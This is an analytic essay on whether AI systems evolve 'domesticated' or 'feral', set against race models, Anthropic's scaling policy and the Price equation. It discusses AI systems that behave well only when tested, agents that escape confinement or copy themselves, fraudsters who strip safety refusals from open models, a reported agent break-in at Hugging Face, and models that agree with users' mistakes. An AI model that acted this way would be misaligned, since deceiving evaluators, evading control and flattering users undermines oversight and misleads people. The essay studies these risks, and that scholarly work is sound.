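The strongest reply to the domestication argument is *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper considers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It makes nearly the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

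Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, in which small programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave the programs no goal. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that parasites appeared that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. It also reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, and accept that most current work on self-improving AI takes place in closed test environments.

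They argue, however, that some of this work is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, tests that version and adds it to the archive if it looks promising. Because the agents write code, the process also improves their ability to modify themselves.

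Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), replies that this is still breeding. The agents reproduce according to their scores on two sets of programming problems that people chose, SWE-bench and Polyglot. None of the agents copies itself outside the experiment.

Boudry is right that people do the selecting. But his paper with Friederich explains that evolution can be directed at two points, the creation of variants and the selection among them, and the Darwin Gödel Machine already creates its own variants. It is therefore less domesticated than a conventional model, even though people still control selection, which Boudry and Friederich consider more important.

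### Whether many selectors amount to blind selection

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that the domestication argument assumes central control. In passages that Boudry quotes from their April paper, they point to open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify. They say that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, and that the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

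Boudry answers that most domestication also happened without a central programme. The crops and dogs of medieval Europe came from thousands of farmers and breeders making their own choices, often without much thought. Because breeders wanted different things, they produced many kinds of dog. A market with many kinds of AI customer should likewise be less likely to converge on a single type of AI, such as one that seeks dominance.

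Boudry is right as a matter of definition, because selection is blind only if no foresighted agent decides which variants to copy, and a hospital that chooses an AI assistant is a foresighted agent. But a set of deliberate choices can still produce a result that none of the choosers considered. Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's category for this, "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without intending to. Darwin placed it between methodical breeding and natural selection.

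The claim that diverse aims prevent convergence holds only if no trait helps to meet all of them. Suppose hospitals choose their assistants for accuracy, banks for cost, warehouses for speed and games studios for charm. In each industry, half the assistants push on when they meet an obstacle and half stop to ask, and no buyer checks for the difference. If pushing on improves an assistant's score by all four standards, the ratio of assistants that push on to those that stop might grow by a tenth every year in every industry. After ten years, 72 per cent of all assistants would push on, although no buyer had asked for the trait. If pushing on helped in two industries and hurt equally in the other two, the shares would be 72 per cent in the first pair and 28 per cent in the second, and the overall share would still be half.

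So diverse aims protect only against traits that help with some aims and hinder others. Dog breeders, for example, wanted different sizes, coats and skills, and the breeds diverged in those respects. But almost every breeder also wanted a dog that didn't bite its owner, and the breeds are much alike in that respect. Whether AI customers are pushing their systems towards a shared trait, and whether they would want that trait, depends on what their tasks have in common.

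In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich also write that for AI systems to stay domesticated, decisions to copy or discard them must follow "some overarching principles of planning". The multi-breeder reply cannot meet this standard, because thousands of unconnected customers have no such plan. The paper also describes people who pass on songs and superstitions without reflection as taking part in relatively blind evolution, even though people do all the copying. A company that adopts an AI system because its competitors have done so is in much the same position.

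Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that different people select AI systems at different stages. A developer may choose docile models, but a social platform may then prefer versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may prefer versions that get past security filters. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with fraud and publishes its weights. One fraudster removes the refusals and shares the result. Soon the copies circulating among fraudsters will be the ones that don't refuse, even though the developer selected for refusal.

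Boudry accepts that this can happen but denies that it is blind selection, because bad actors are breeding AI for traits they want. Tobacco companies also designed cigarettes to be addictive, and nobody needs evolutionary theory to explain why. Boudry makes the same objection to a remark in the April paper that one might ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for sugar and cannabis for its active ingredient. He compares this to saying that poodles manipulate us with their fluffiness.

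That is a good answer when somebody wants the harmful trait, as the fraudsters do. But nobody in the four industries wanted pushy assistants, and a list of everyone's intentions would not have predicted them. Boudry's reply shows that such a market isn't wild, but not that the people in it control where it is going.

### Breeding for intelligence

Breeding cattle for milk did not make them better at escaping. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI is different, because developers are breeding it for the trait that lets people control other species. A figure in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement of the April paper, shows this contrast. In the upper half, breeders select for traits that don't affect their control over an organism's reproduction, and they keep that control. In the lower half, developers select for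 higher scores on tests of ability, and their control may weaken as the scores rise.

Boudry replies that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Programmers have bred chess computers for playing strength for decades, and these now beat every grandmaster but have become no harder to control. A wish for power would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

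The chess example shows that a system can have ability without motive, but the biologists' argument concerns both. A chess program has access only to the board, so extra skill gives it no means of escape. A general-purpose agent that gets better at writing software also gets better at finding weaknesses in the software that confines it. Even if the agent is just as likely as before to try to escape, an attempt is more likely to succeed.

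In their rejoinder of July 2026, Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding under full human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour are poor at finding rare failures. They add that the trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse.

If a system fails disastrously on one task in a million, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the flaw. Once customers give the system ten million tasks a day, it will fail disastrously on about ten of them. A breeder who looks only at the trial would choose this system over a slightly less capable one that never fails.

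Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), grants that people will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour and that this carries risks. But breeders were in the same position for thousands of years, selecting dogs without knowing anything about genes. Potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again, as the joint paper had already conceded, but such accidents didn't make their selection blind.

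Boudry is right that opacity doesn't turn breeding into wild evolution, but the comparison with breeding is less reassuring about the consequences. If a new potato variety is poisonous, some people get ill, and the breeder discards it and tries again. This trial and error works only when the errors are small enough to survive. An AI system, unlike a potato, may also be able to tell a test from ordinary use.

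### Whether deception presupposes selfishness

Hendrycks argues that systems which behave well only under observation would survive testing. This is also an objection to the domestication argument. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent that understood how people select it would try to undermine its own domestication. But they say such an agent is already selfish. Using its deception to explain why AI systems become selfish would therefore assume what we set out to explain.

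They also say that a truly Darwinian version would require deception to continue over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the one before. Developers would also have to fail at every stage to select against it. They know of no good reason to expect that. An AI that became deceptive in a single step might still cause a catastrophe, but natural selection would not explain it.

Appealing to concealment is circular only if it is meant to explain where selfishness first came from. Selection explains why a trait becomes more or less common, not how it first arose. The first selfish variants could come from another source, such as the mimicry that Drexler describes, and concealment could then explain why developers failed to remove them.

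Concealment doesn't require selfish intentions. Boudry gives the example of a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators without the moth knowing it. An AI system could likewise behave well in tests and badly elsewhere only because its training data looked more like the tests than like real use. Developers who select on test results would keep such a system.

Removing AI variants that fail a test does not by itself make concealment common. Suppose that, of 1,000 variants, 990 behave well everywhere, 8 misbehave openly and 2 misbehave only when nobody is testing them. A perfect test for open misbehaviour removes the 8. Concealers then make up all the remaining bad variants, up from one in five, but still only about 0.2 per cent of the population. Whether they become more common depends on what happens after the test.

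Concealers can take over only if their hidden behaviour also gives them an advantage over honest variants. If that advantage let them gain on the honest variants by a tenth in each round of copying, they would need about 65 rounds to reach half the population. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right that a takeover requires many generations and a failure to respond, and that a good test alone doesn't create a population of deceivers. Their charge of circularity adds little to these two requirements.

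In July, Müller and colleagues avoided the problem by placing deception before uncontrolled evolution, so selection doesn't have to explain the deception. They argue that deception, "whether evolved or emerging from training", gives an AI leverage over people. An AI with such leverage could acquire new abilities, including the ability to copy itself with inherited variations, and that would start uncontrolled evolution.

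Boudry objects that language models don't really deceive. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver or its genes, so it requires something whose survival is at stake. A language model that produces false statements is continuing a story in the way its training texts suggest, just as it does when it declares its love for a user in a romantic role-play. Boudry writes that once the model is in use, its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

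That last claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay, in which Boudry argued that deceptive behaviour lowers a model's fitness because AI companies retrain the model and select against the behaviour in later releases. If a company retrains the models it catches deceiving people, a model's future does depend on whether it gets caught. And a person who acts on a false statement is no better off if the system that produced it had nothing to gain.

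A disagreement about goals underlies this dispute. Boudry thinks most fears of AI takeover confuse the lasting drives of an evolved animal with the narrow targets that people give to software. In his view, a language model will never act without a request. A reader objected in the comments that AI agents now work on their own for long stretches, and cited an incident in July 2026 in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because those agents had no history of competition in the wild, the incident supports Boudry's view that bad behaviour in current AI is not a product of blind evolution. But it also suggests that the absence of animal drives is a poor guarantee of good conduct.

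### Feral AI

All the parties agree that losing control of AI reproduction could be dangerous. An animal goes feral when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates. AI systems would go feral, in Boudry and Friederich's sense, if they copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time and money, selection would favour the ones best at surviving and spreading. Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks's fears would then be justified, and that such systems might resist being switched off.

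Boudry also supports the biologists' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. In the earlier essay, he thought it plausible that somebody would eventually release one anyway, by accident or on purpose. Both sides expect feral systems to be very hard to eradicate, because incomplete measures would spare the most resistant, as antibiotics do with bacteria.

The disagreement is over how close this is and how bad it would be. In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry called the comparison overblown because the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while people have controlled AI for its whole history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach humans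 and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves, some without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say the ability makes the move to an ecosystem possible.

Müller and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the timing is a reason to act now. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm, as when several countries suspended a Covid-19 vaccine over blood clots that Covid-19 itself caused far more often. But Boudry accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk could justify a stricter rule, so the two sides are closer on policy than on the timing.

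Boudry expects a long contest with feral AI that neither side wins. Computer viruses have been around for decades, and defenders have always caught up before the damage became catastrophic. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AI systems could help to hunt the feral ones. The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks, because most of them don't mutate. Boudry and Friederich had classed them as a marginal case of evolution for that reason. Boudry also notes that early humans were an exception among predators, as they were far more intelligent than the large animals they hunted and drove several species to extinction. He answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI of similar ability, but this is reassuring only if the domesticated systems are both capable and trustworthy.

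Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't think AI needs superior intelligence to endanger people. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their argument, the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

A feral population would also start from domesticated ancestors. A reader commented under Boudry's essay that feral dogs are not wolves. They still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred. AI systems that escaped might likewise keep much of their docility at first. How long it lasted would depend on whether it put them at a disadvantage against other escaped systems.

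Boudry and Friederich add that feral AI need not evolve blindly. They suggest that very intelligent systems that had escaped human control might plan their own successors, and they see no reason why such systems would leave their future to random variation and competition. They infer that natural selection will matter less as intelligence increases. That would follow if one system, or a group that could keep its agreements, did all the planning. But like Alder and Birch, several systems competing for the same chips and electricity could foresee a bad result without being able to prevent it alone.

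## The case that race models already say it

The race argument already covers competitors that foresee a bad result but can't prevent it, and the redundancy objection is that it covers the rest of the evolutionary account too. The objection applies even if AI systems meet the Lewontin conditions and the dangerous ones could win. If those systems win because someone earns more by building or buying them, the payoffs already explain the result, and calling it "selection" adds nothing to the explanation.

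Hendrycks's examples support the objection. In the customs example, the loose agent spreads because each false declaration adds £1,000 on average, and it loses that advantage if the fine rises to £30,000. A manager who calculated the returns would pick the loose agent today because of the same advantage that would make it common through imitation after five years. Hendrycks and colleagues also give a single set of suggestions for the AI race as a whole, including safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, with no separate remedy for the evolutionary part.

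If the objection is right, an evolutionary analysis of a race should never predict anything that an ordinary analysis of the same payoffs does not. Researchers have modelled AI races both ways, so we can check this.

### Teams that calculate

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard race model with rational players. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

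A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and finishing first instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

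$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which teams trade safety for speed. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level equal to μ, the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race, divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. If the result is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Two teams with μ = 1 and complete enmity each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If there are only two teams and they halve their enmity, they choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

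More surprisingly, this race is more dangerous when the teams have information about their capabilities. If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. The chance is also 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, because the leader then cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind.

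Nothing in this model reproduces. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a long race could reach its equilibrium through a ratchet, with each team cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others, but each cut would still be a team's decision. The result about information has no obvious evolutionary counterpart either, because it depends on what the teams know. However, the teams choose only how careful to be, so the model cannot represent traits that they don't choose.

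### The same payoffs in a population

A simpler race makes the comparison with evolution easier. Two careful companies get 3 each, and two hasty ones get 1 each. When a careful company meets a hasty one, the hasty one gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. As with Alder and Birch, a company gets 1 more by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so two rational companies hurry and end up with 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

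An evolutionary analysis starts instead with a large population of companies that don't calculate at all. Each has a fixed policy and meets rivals at random, and policies that earn more become more common. The usual way to describe this is the replicator equation. If $x$ is the share of hasty companies, $f_H$ is their average payoff and $\bar{f}$ is the average payoff in the whole population, then

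$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(f_H - \bar{f})$$

Here a hasty company earns 4 − 3x on average, a careful one earns 3 − 3x, and the population average is 3 − 2x. The hasty share x therefore grows at the rate x(1 − x), which is positive as long as both policies exist. From a start of 1 per cent, it reaches half after about 4.6 units of time and 99 per cent after about 9.2, while the average payoff falls from almost 3 to about 1. The equation doesn't set the unit of time, which could be a month or a decade.

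Both analyses predict that the companies end up hasty, so the objection is right for this race. The evolutionary version does slightly worse. If no company is hasty at the start, its equation predicts that they all stay careful forever because there is no hasty policy to copy, but a real manager would think of one without an example.

### A race with two stable outcomes

Now suppose that customers and insurers care enough about safety to make haste less tempting. Two careful companies get 4 each, and two hasty ones get 2 each. When a hasty company faces a careful one, the hasty company gets 3 and the careful one still gets 0. A company now does best by matching its rival, since being careful gets it 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and being hasty gets it 2 instead of 0 against a hasty one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all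 keep to their posts.

Both companies being careful is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both being hasty. Everyone would prefer the first, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which will happen.

The replicator equation does predict which outcome the population reaches, provided we know where it starts. If x is the share of hasty companies, a careful company earns 4 − 4x on average and a hasty one earns 3 − x, so caution spreads only if x is below one third. With 30 per cent of companies hasty, careful ones earn 2.8 against 2.7, and the population ends up entirely careful. With 40 per cent hasty, careful companies earn 2.4 against 2.6, and everyone ends up hasty. A fairly small difference in the starting share of hasty companies therefore determines whether all companies eventually earn 4 or 2.

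The objector has a good reply to this apparent gain for the evolutionary account. A rational company that puts the chance of meeting a hasty rival at p would compare the same two expressions, with p in place of x, and would choose caution if p were below one third. If companies base their expectations on what the industry did last year, they reach the same outcome by calculating as they would by copying. The equilibrium analysis alone left out the industry's history, but expectations can bring it in just as well as selection can.

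The two processes still respond differently to news. If nine companies in ten are hasty, copying the best earners can only make things worse. But companies that calculate could all switch to caution in a single day if a credible agreement convinced each of them that the others would too. Whether an industry can jump from one outcome to the other is therefore some evidence about which process is at work.

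The replicator equation applies to anything that spreads according to its payoff. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies it to three types of language-model agent with different objectives. In one of the games, one type comes to dominate from almost any starting mix. This is closer to what Hendrycks has in mind, because the variants are AI agents and not companies. But the spread is calculated, not observed: the paper measures the agents' payoffs and uses the equation to work out what would happen if success led to copying.

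### Evolutionary models of the race

Researchers who study the evolution of cooperation built the best-known evolutionary model of an AI race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a version in which pairs of developers need a certain number of rounds of work to reach a large prize. A developer that skips safety works s times as fast but has a probability p of losing everything in a setback. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

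Suppose the prize is close and far outweighs any other income. If everyone is safe, each developer can expect half the prize. If everyone is unsafe, each can expect half the prize s times as quickly, but only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when p is above 1 − 1/s.

To find out what they will actually do, Han and colleagues assume "social learning". From time to time one developer compares its payoff, $f_A$, with another's, $f_B$, and adopts the other's policy with probability

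$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

The number β is the intensity of selection. When β is zero, the developer decides at random whether to copy another, and when β is high, it almost always copies whoever earns more. Under this rule, safe policies spread more easily than unsafe ones only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is below 33 per cent, unsafe development spreads and developers are better off, so Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm. Between 33 and 78 per cent, which they call the dilemma zone, unsafe development spreads even though all would gain from safety. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety on their own. Adding more developers widens the dilemma zone until it covers this upper range too. When the prize is far off, safe development usually spreads,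 sometimes even where society would gain from more risk-taking.

Most of this can be derived without evolution. The 33 per cent threshold comes from comparing two payoffs. The same payoffs show that safety is a best reply to safety once the risk passes 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 per cent, while haste is practically always a best reply to haste. Between 33 and 67 per cent the race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and rational developers would cut corners just as the imitators do. Imitation settles something that equilibrium analysis leaves open only above 67 per cent, where the race becomes a stag hunt. There it favours haste up to 78 per cent and safety beyond it.

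Even the 78 per cent threshold can be interpreted in terms of rational choice, as the point at which a developer would switch to safety if it thought its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. By the same test, a developer in the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2 would choose haste, since caution would yield 2 on average and haste 2.5. So if companies in a finite population occasionally change policy at random, the population will be hasty most of the time, even if it began cautious.

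These models describe imitation by deliberate actors, which counts as natural selection in the minimal sense but not as blind selection. A developer that copies a successful rival does so in order to succeed, though it knows less than Armstrong's teams do. Selection in these models acts on companies' safety policies. The AI systems themselves don't appear, so the models can't support any claim about the traits those systems will acquire.

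The results of both kinds of model also depend on what they assume about the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this literature, finds that most models assume a winner-takes-all race, but notes that AI development need not work that way if institutions favour cooperation. They could do so, for example, through shared safety benchmarks or a "Windfall Clause" under which companies would share extraordinary profits. A smaller or shared prize would make caution more attractive to both calculating teams and imitators.

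### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports a test of a version of this model on paid volunteers between June 2024 and July 2025. The researchers recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps.

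Playing Unsafe earned more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while in a mixed pair the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units (worth £2) but risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

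People played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted less Unsafe play at 90 per cent than at 60. They had also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their play, but it didn't. In the 10 per cent version, which they added later, two players who always played Unsafe could expect about 61 units each and two who never did could expect 59, so playing Unsafe wasn't a collective mistake.

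The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses. The best predictor of an Unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one, which roughly doubled the odds. People who began with an Unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make others later. The effect in the paper's title is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, falling behind was associated with more Unsafe play, but only when both players had just played Safe, and the result barely reached statistical significance. In a simpler analysis, falling behind was associated with slightly less Unsafe play.

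Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted an evolutionary model in which players copy successful strategies. They added a strategy that opens with Unsafe and afterwards copies the opponent. When selection is strong, the strategy that always plays Unsafe dominates at 10 per cent risk, the one that opens with Unsafe dominates at 60 per cent, and the one that opens with Safe dominates at 90 per cent. These results match the game's Nash equilibria, so the evolutionary step adds little that couldn't be worked out from the payoffs.

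At 90 per cent risk, however, the model with strong selection predicts almost no Unsafe play, whereas people played Unsafe more than half the time. The model fit best with selection almost turned off (β = 0.01) and a 5 per cent rate of random changes in strategy. At that setting, a player who sees another strategy earning 50 units more has only a 62 per cent chance of adopting it, compared with 50 per cent if payoffs had no influence. The model reproduces the broad pattern mainly because it allows for so much noise.

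The experiment didn't involve selection. Each participant ran one race against one opponent and never saw how other pairs had fared, so no successful strategy could spread. The results suggest that people in a race pay more attention to their rivals than to the risk, which is useful to know but fits the older race argument. The setting is also unusual because only a winner could suffer a setback. At 90 per cent risk, opening with Safe is appealing partly because it leaves a player half a step behind a hasty opponent, and so out of first place, where the setback falls. In a real AI race, a disaster might also harm the loser.

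A follow-up with AI players is a stronger challenge to the objection. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race. Models that played Unsafe about equally often could still respond quite differently to risk, to their opponent and to being ahead. Many of these differences may not mean much, because some models that could recite the rules lost track of the race, and rewording the task sometimes changed the models' moves. But if companies hand such decisions to AI systems that behave differently under identical payoffs, the payoffs alone no longer predict what happens, because the outcome also depends on which systems people copy.

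### An older dispute about companies

Economists debated much the same question in the 1950s. Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that we can explain how firms behave without assuming that their managers know how to maximise profits. In his view, the future is too uncertain for managers to know this, but the market keeps firms that make a profit, whether through skill or luck, and removes those that don't.

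Alchian asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the surviving traffic will be, even though no traveller chose the road for its petrol. Alchian thought real firms were less passive than the travellers, since they also imitate and experiment. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity and innovation to mutation.

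Edith Penrose replied in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that the comparison hides the human decisions that explain how firms behave. Animals compete because they produce more offspring than their surroundings can feed, while firms compete because people want profits, so an account that leaves out what people want can't explain why firms compete at all. Penrose added that people who understand their environment may try to change it instead of adapting to it. AI companies do this whenever they lobby for a law or agree on a common standard.

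Alchian answered in 1953 that the theory didn't depend on biology, which he had used only to make it clearer. His answer concedes half of the redundancy objection, since it makes the biological vocabulary optional. But the argument about survival remains, and it differs from an argument about incentives.

Incentive arguments and Alchian's argument make different assumptions about managers. Suppose that careful companies never change their policy but lose a tenth of their customers to hasty rivals each year. The industry becomes hastier although nobody has decided to be less careful. If instead every company responds to the market by cutting its testing, the industry changes just as much with no company gaining on another. The Price equation can separate these two kinds of change. An incentive argument predicts the second kind, and only if managers care about the incentives. Alchian's argument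 would still apply to managers who didn't care, since they would still lose their customers.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a promise to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a decision that seems to fit both accounts. In the first version, published in 2023, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI.

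Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

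In game theory terms, Anthropic stopped promising caution unconditionally and made some of its caution conditional on its rivals' caution. An appendix to the February policy commits it to delay development if necessary in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In the second, every leading competitor can make such a case and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs.

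The second commitment makes sense for a player in a stag hunt, who prefers caution as long as the others are cautious, but not for one in a prisoner's dilemma, who would want to hurry even then. If Anthropic thought the chance of a hasty rival was above the threshold (one third, with the payoffs used earlier), giving up the unconditional promise was rational. The promise may never have been quite unconditional, because *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, notes that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

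An evolutionary description of the same decision would treat the pause commitment as a variant with low fitness. A company that kept the commitment would fall behind whenever it had to pause, and would have less money and fewer imitators. Before long, none of the leading developers would have such a commitment. Anthropic's remark about who would "set the pace" is close to this argument.

But selection adds nothing to the explanation of the decision. No developer had lost its place by pausing. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and reports in the accompanying announcement that it had been able to introduce its current safeguards alone at a reasonable cost (Anthropic, 2026). The company changed course because of what it expected to happen, and in that respect it resembles the former OpenAI staff in Hendrycks's textbook.

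Anthropic also had reasons other than competition, none of which was a difference in fitness between policies. It found that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and some safeguards future models would need were probably beyond any single company.

The earlier history of the policy is a better example of copying. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its publication in 2023, so at that stage the more careful policy spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes how the company encourages this. New recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then become more interested in those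 practices. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised. But Penrose would have noticed that somebody makes a decision at every step, and that Amodei is deliberately trying to change the environment in which rivals compete.

Selection could add something in the case that didn't happen, where Anthropic's managers kept the promise despite heavy losses because they cared more about safety than about their position. A race model can represent such managers by giving them different payoffs, and it would then predict that they pause. Alchian's argument also predicts that their restraint would make little difference to the industry, because less careful companies would take the lead. If that is true, replacing a company's leaders with more conscientious ones won't help much, and someone who looked only at the leaders' motives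 would miss this.

That prediction depends on a pausing company losing ground, and there is little evidence that it would. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of its new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up. Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so investors did not immediately penalise the delay. However, delaying a release is a smaller sacrifice than halting development, and a day's trading reflects what investors expect, not which company will lead in two years. A handful of leading developers also can't show a pattern as clearly as Alchian's thousands of travellers, since one good product or bad decision can outweigh any steady advantage from haste.

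## How much of the change in AI systems is selection and how much is design

The average AI system can change through selection or through design. Suppose that assistants agree with their users' mistakes more often this year than last. People may have dropped the assistants that contradicted them, or developers may have made every assistant more agreeable. In the early 1970s the evolutionary theorist George Price published an equation that separates these two kinds of change.

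### The Price equation

The equation applies to any population whose members leave successors and have a measurable trait. It splits the change in the average trait from one generation to the next into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls them selection and transmission. The selection term is the covariance between the trait and fitness, which is positive if members with more of the trait leave more successors. The transmission term is the average difference between successors and their parents, with each parent counted in proportion to the successors it leaves. In symbols,

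$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is the trait, $w$ is fitness, $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent's trait and its successors', $E$ is an average over all parents, and a bar marks a population average.

Suppose that three equally common models wrongly agree with their users 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. Users like agreement, so the models leave successors in the proportions 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. If every successor is exactly like its parent, the average rate rises from 20 to 21.33 per cent. The whole increase of 1.33 points comes from the selection term.

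Now suppose developers cut the rate by 5 points in every successor. The selection term is still 1.33, but the transmission term is −5, so the average falls by 3.67 points to 16.33 per cent even though selection favoured the trait.

The equation's transmission term covers every difference between a parent system and its successor, including both deliberate redesign and unintended side effects of training. The selection term can also reflect deliberate decisions, such as a hospital choosing one assistant over another. The two terms therefore don't separate intended changes from accidental ones, so the equation can't settle whether AI systems are domesticated.

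### Which traits developers correct

In the example, a correction of 1.33 points in every successor would keep the average steady. If only one developer makes a correction, the effect depends on how popular that developer's model is. A cut of 5 points in the successors of the most agreeable model would lower the average by a net 0.67 points. The same cut in the successors of the least agreeable model would cancel selection, leaving the average at 20 per cent.

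The developer of the most agreeable model has a good reason not to make it less agreeable. Each extra percentage point of agreement goes with 2 per cent more successors, so if the model agreed 25 per cent of the time instead of 30, its fitness would fall from 1.2 to about 1.1. Alder and Birch were in the same position. The race argument is mostly about the transmission term, because it concerns what developers will do to their own products under pressure. Hendrycks's argument adds the selection term, which can work against the developers' efforts or reinforce them.

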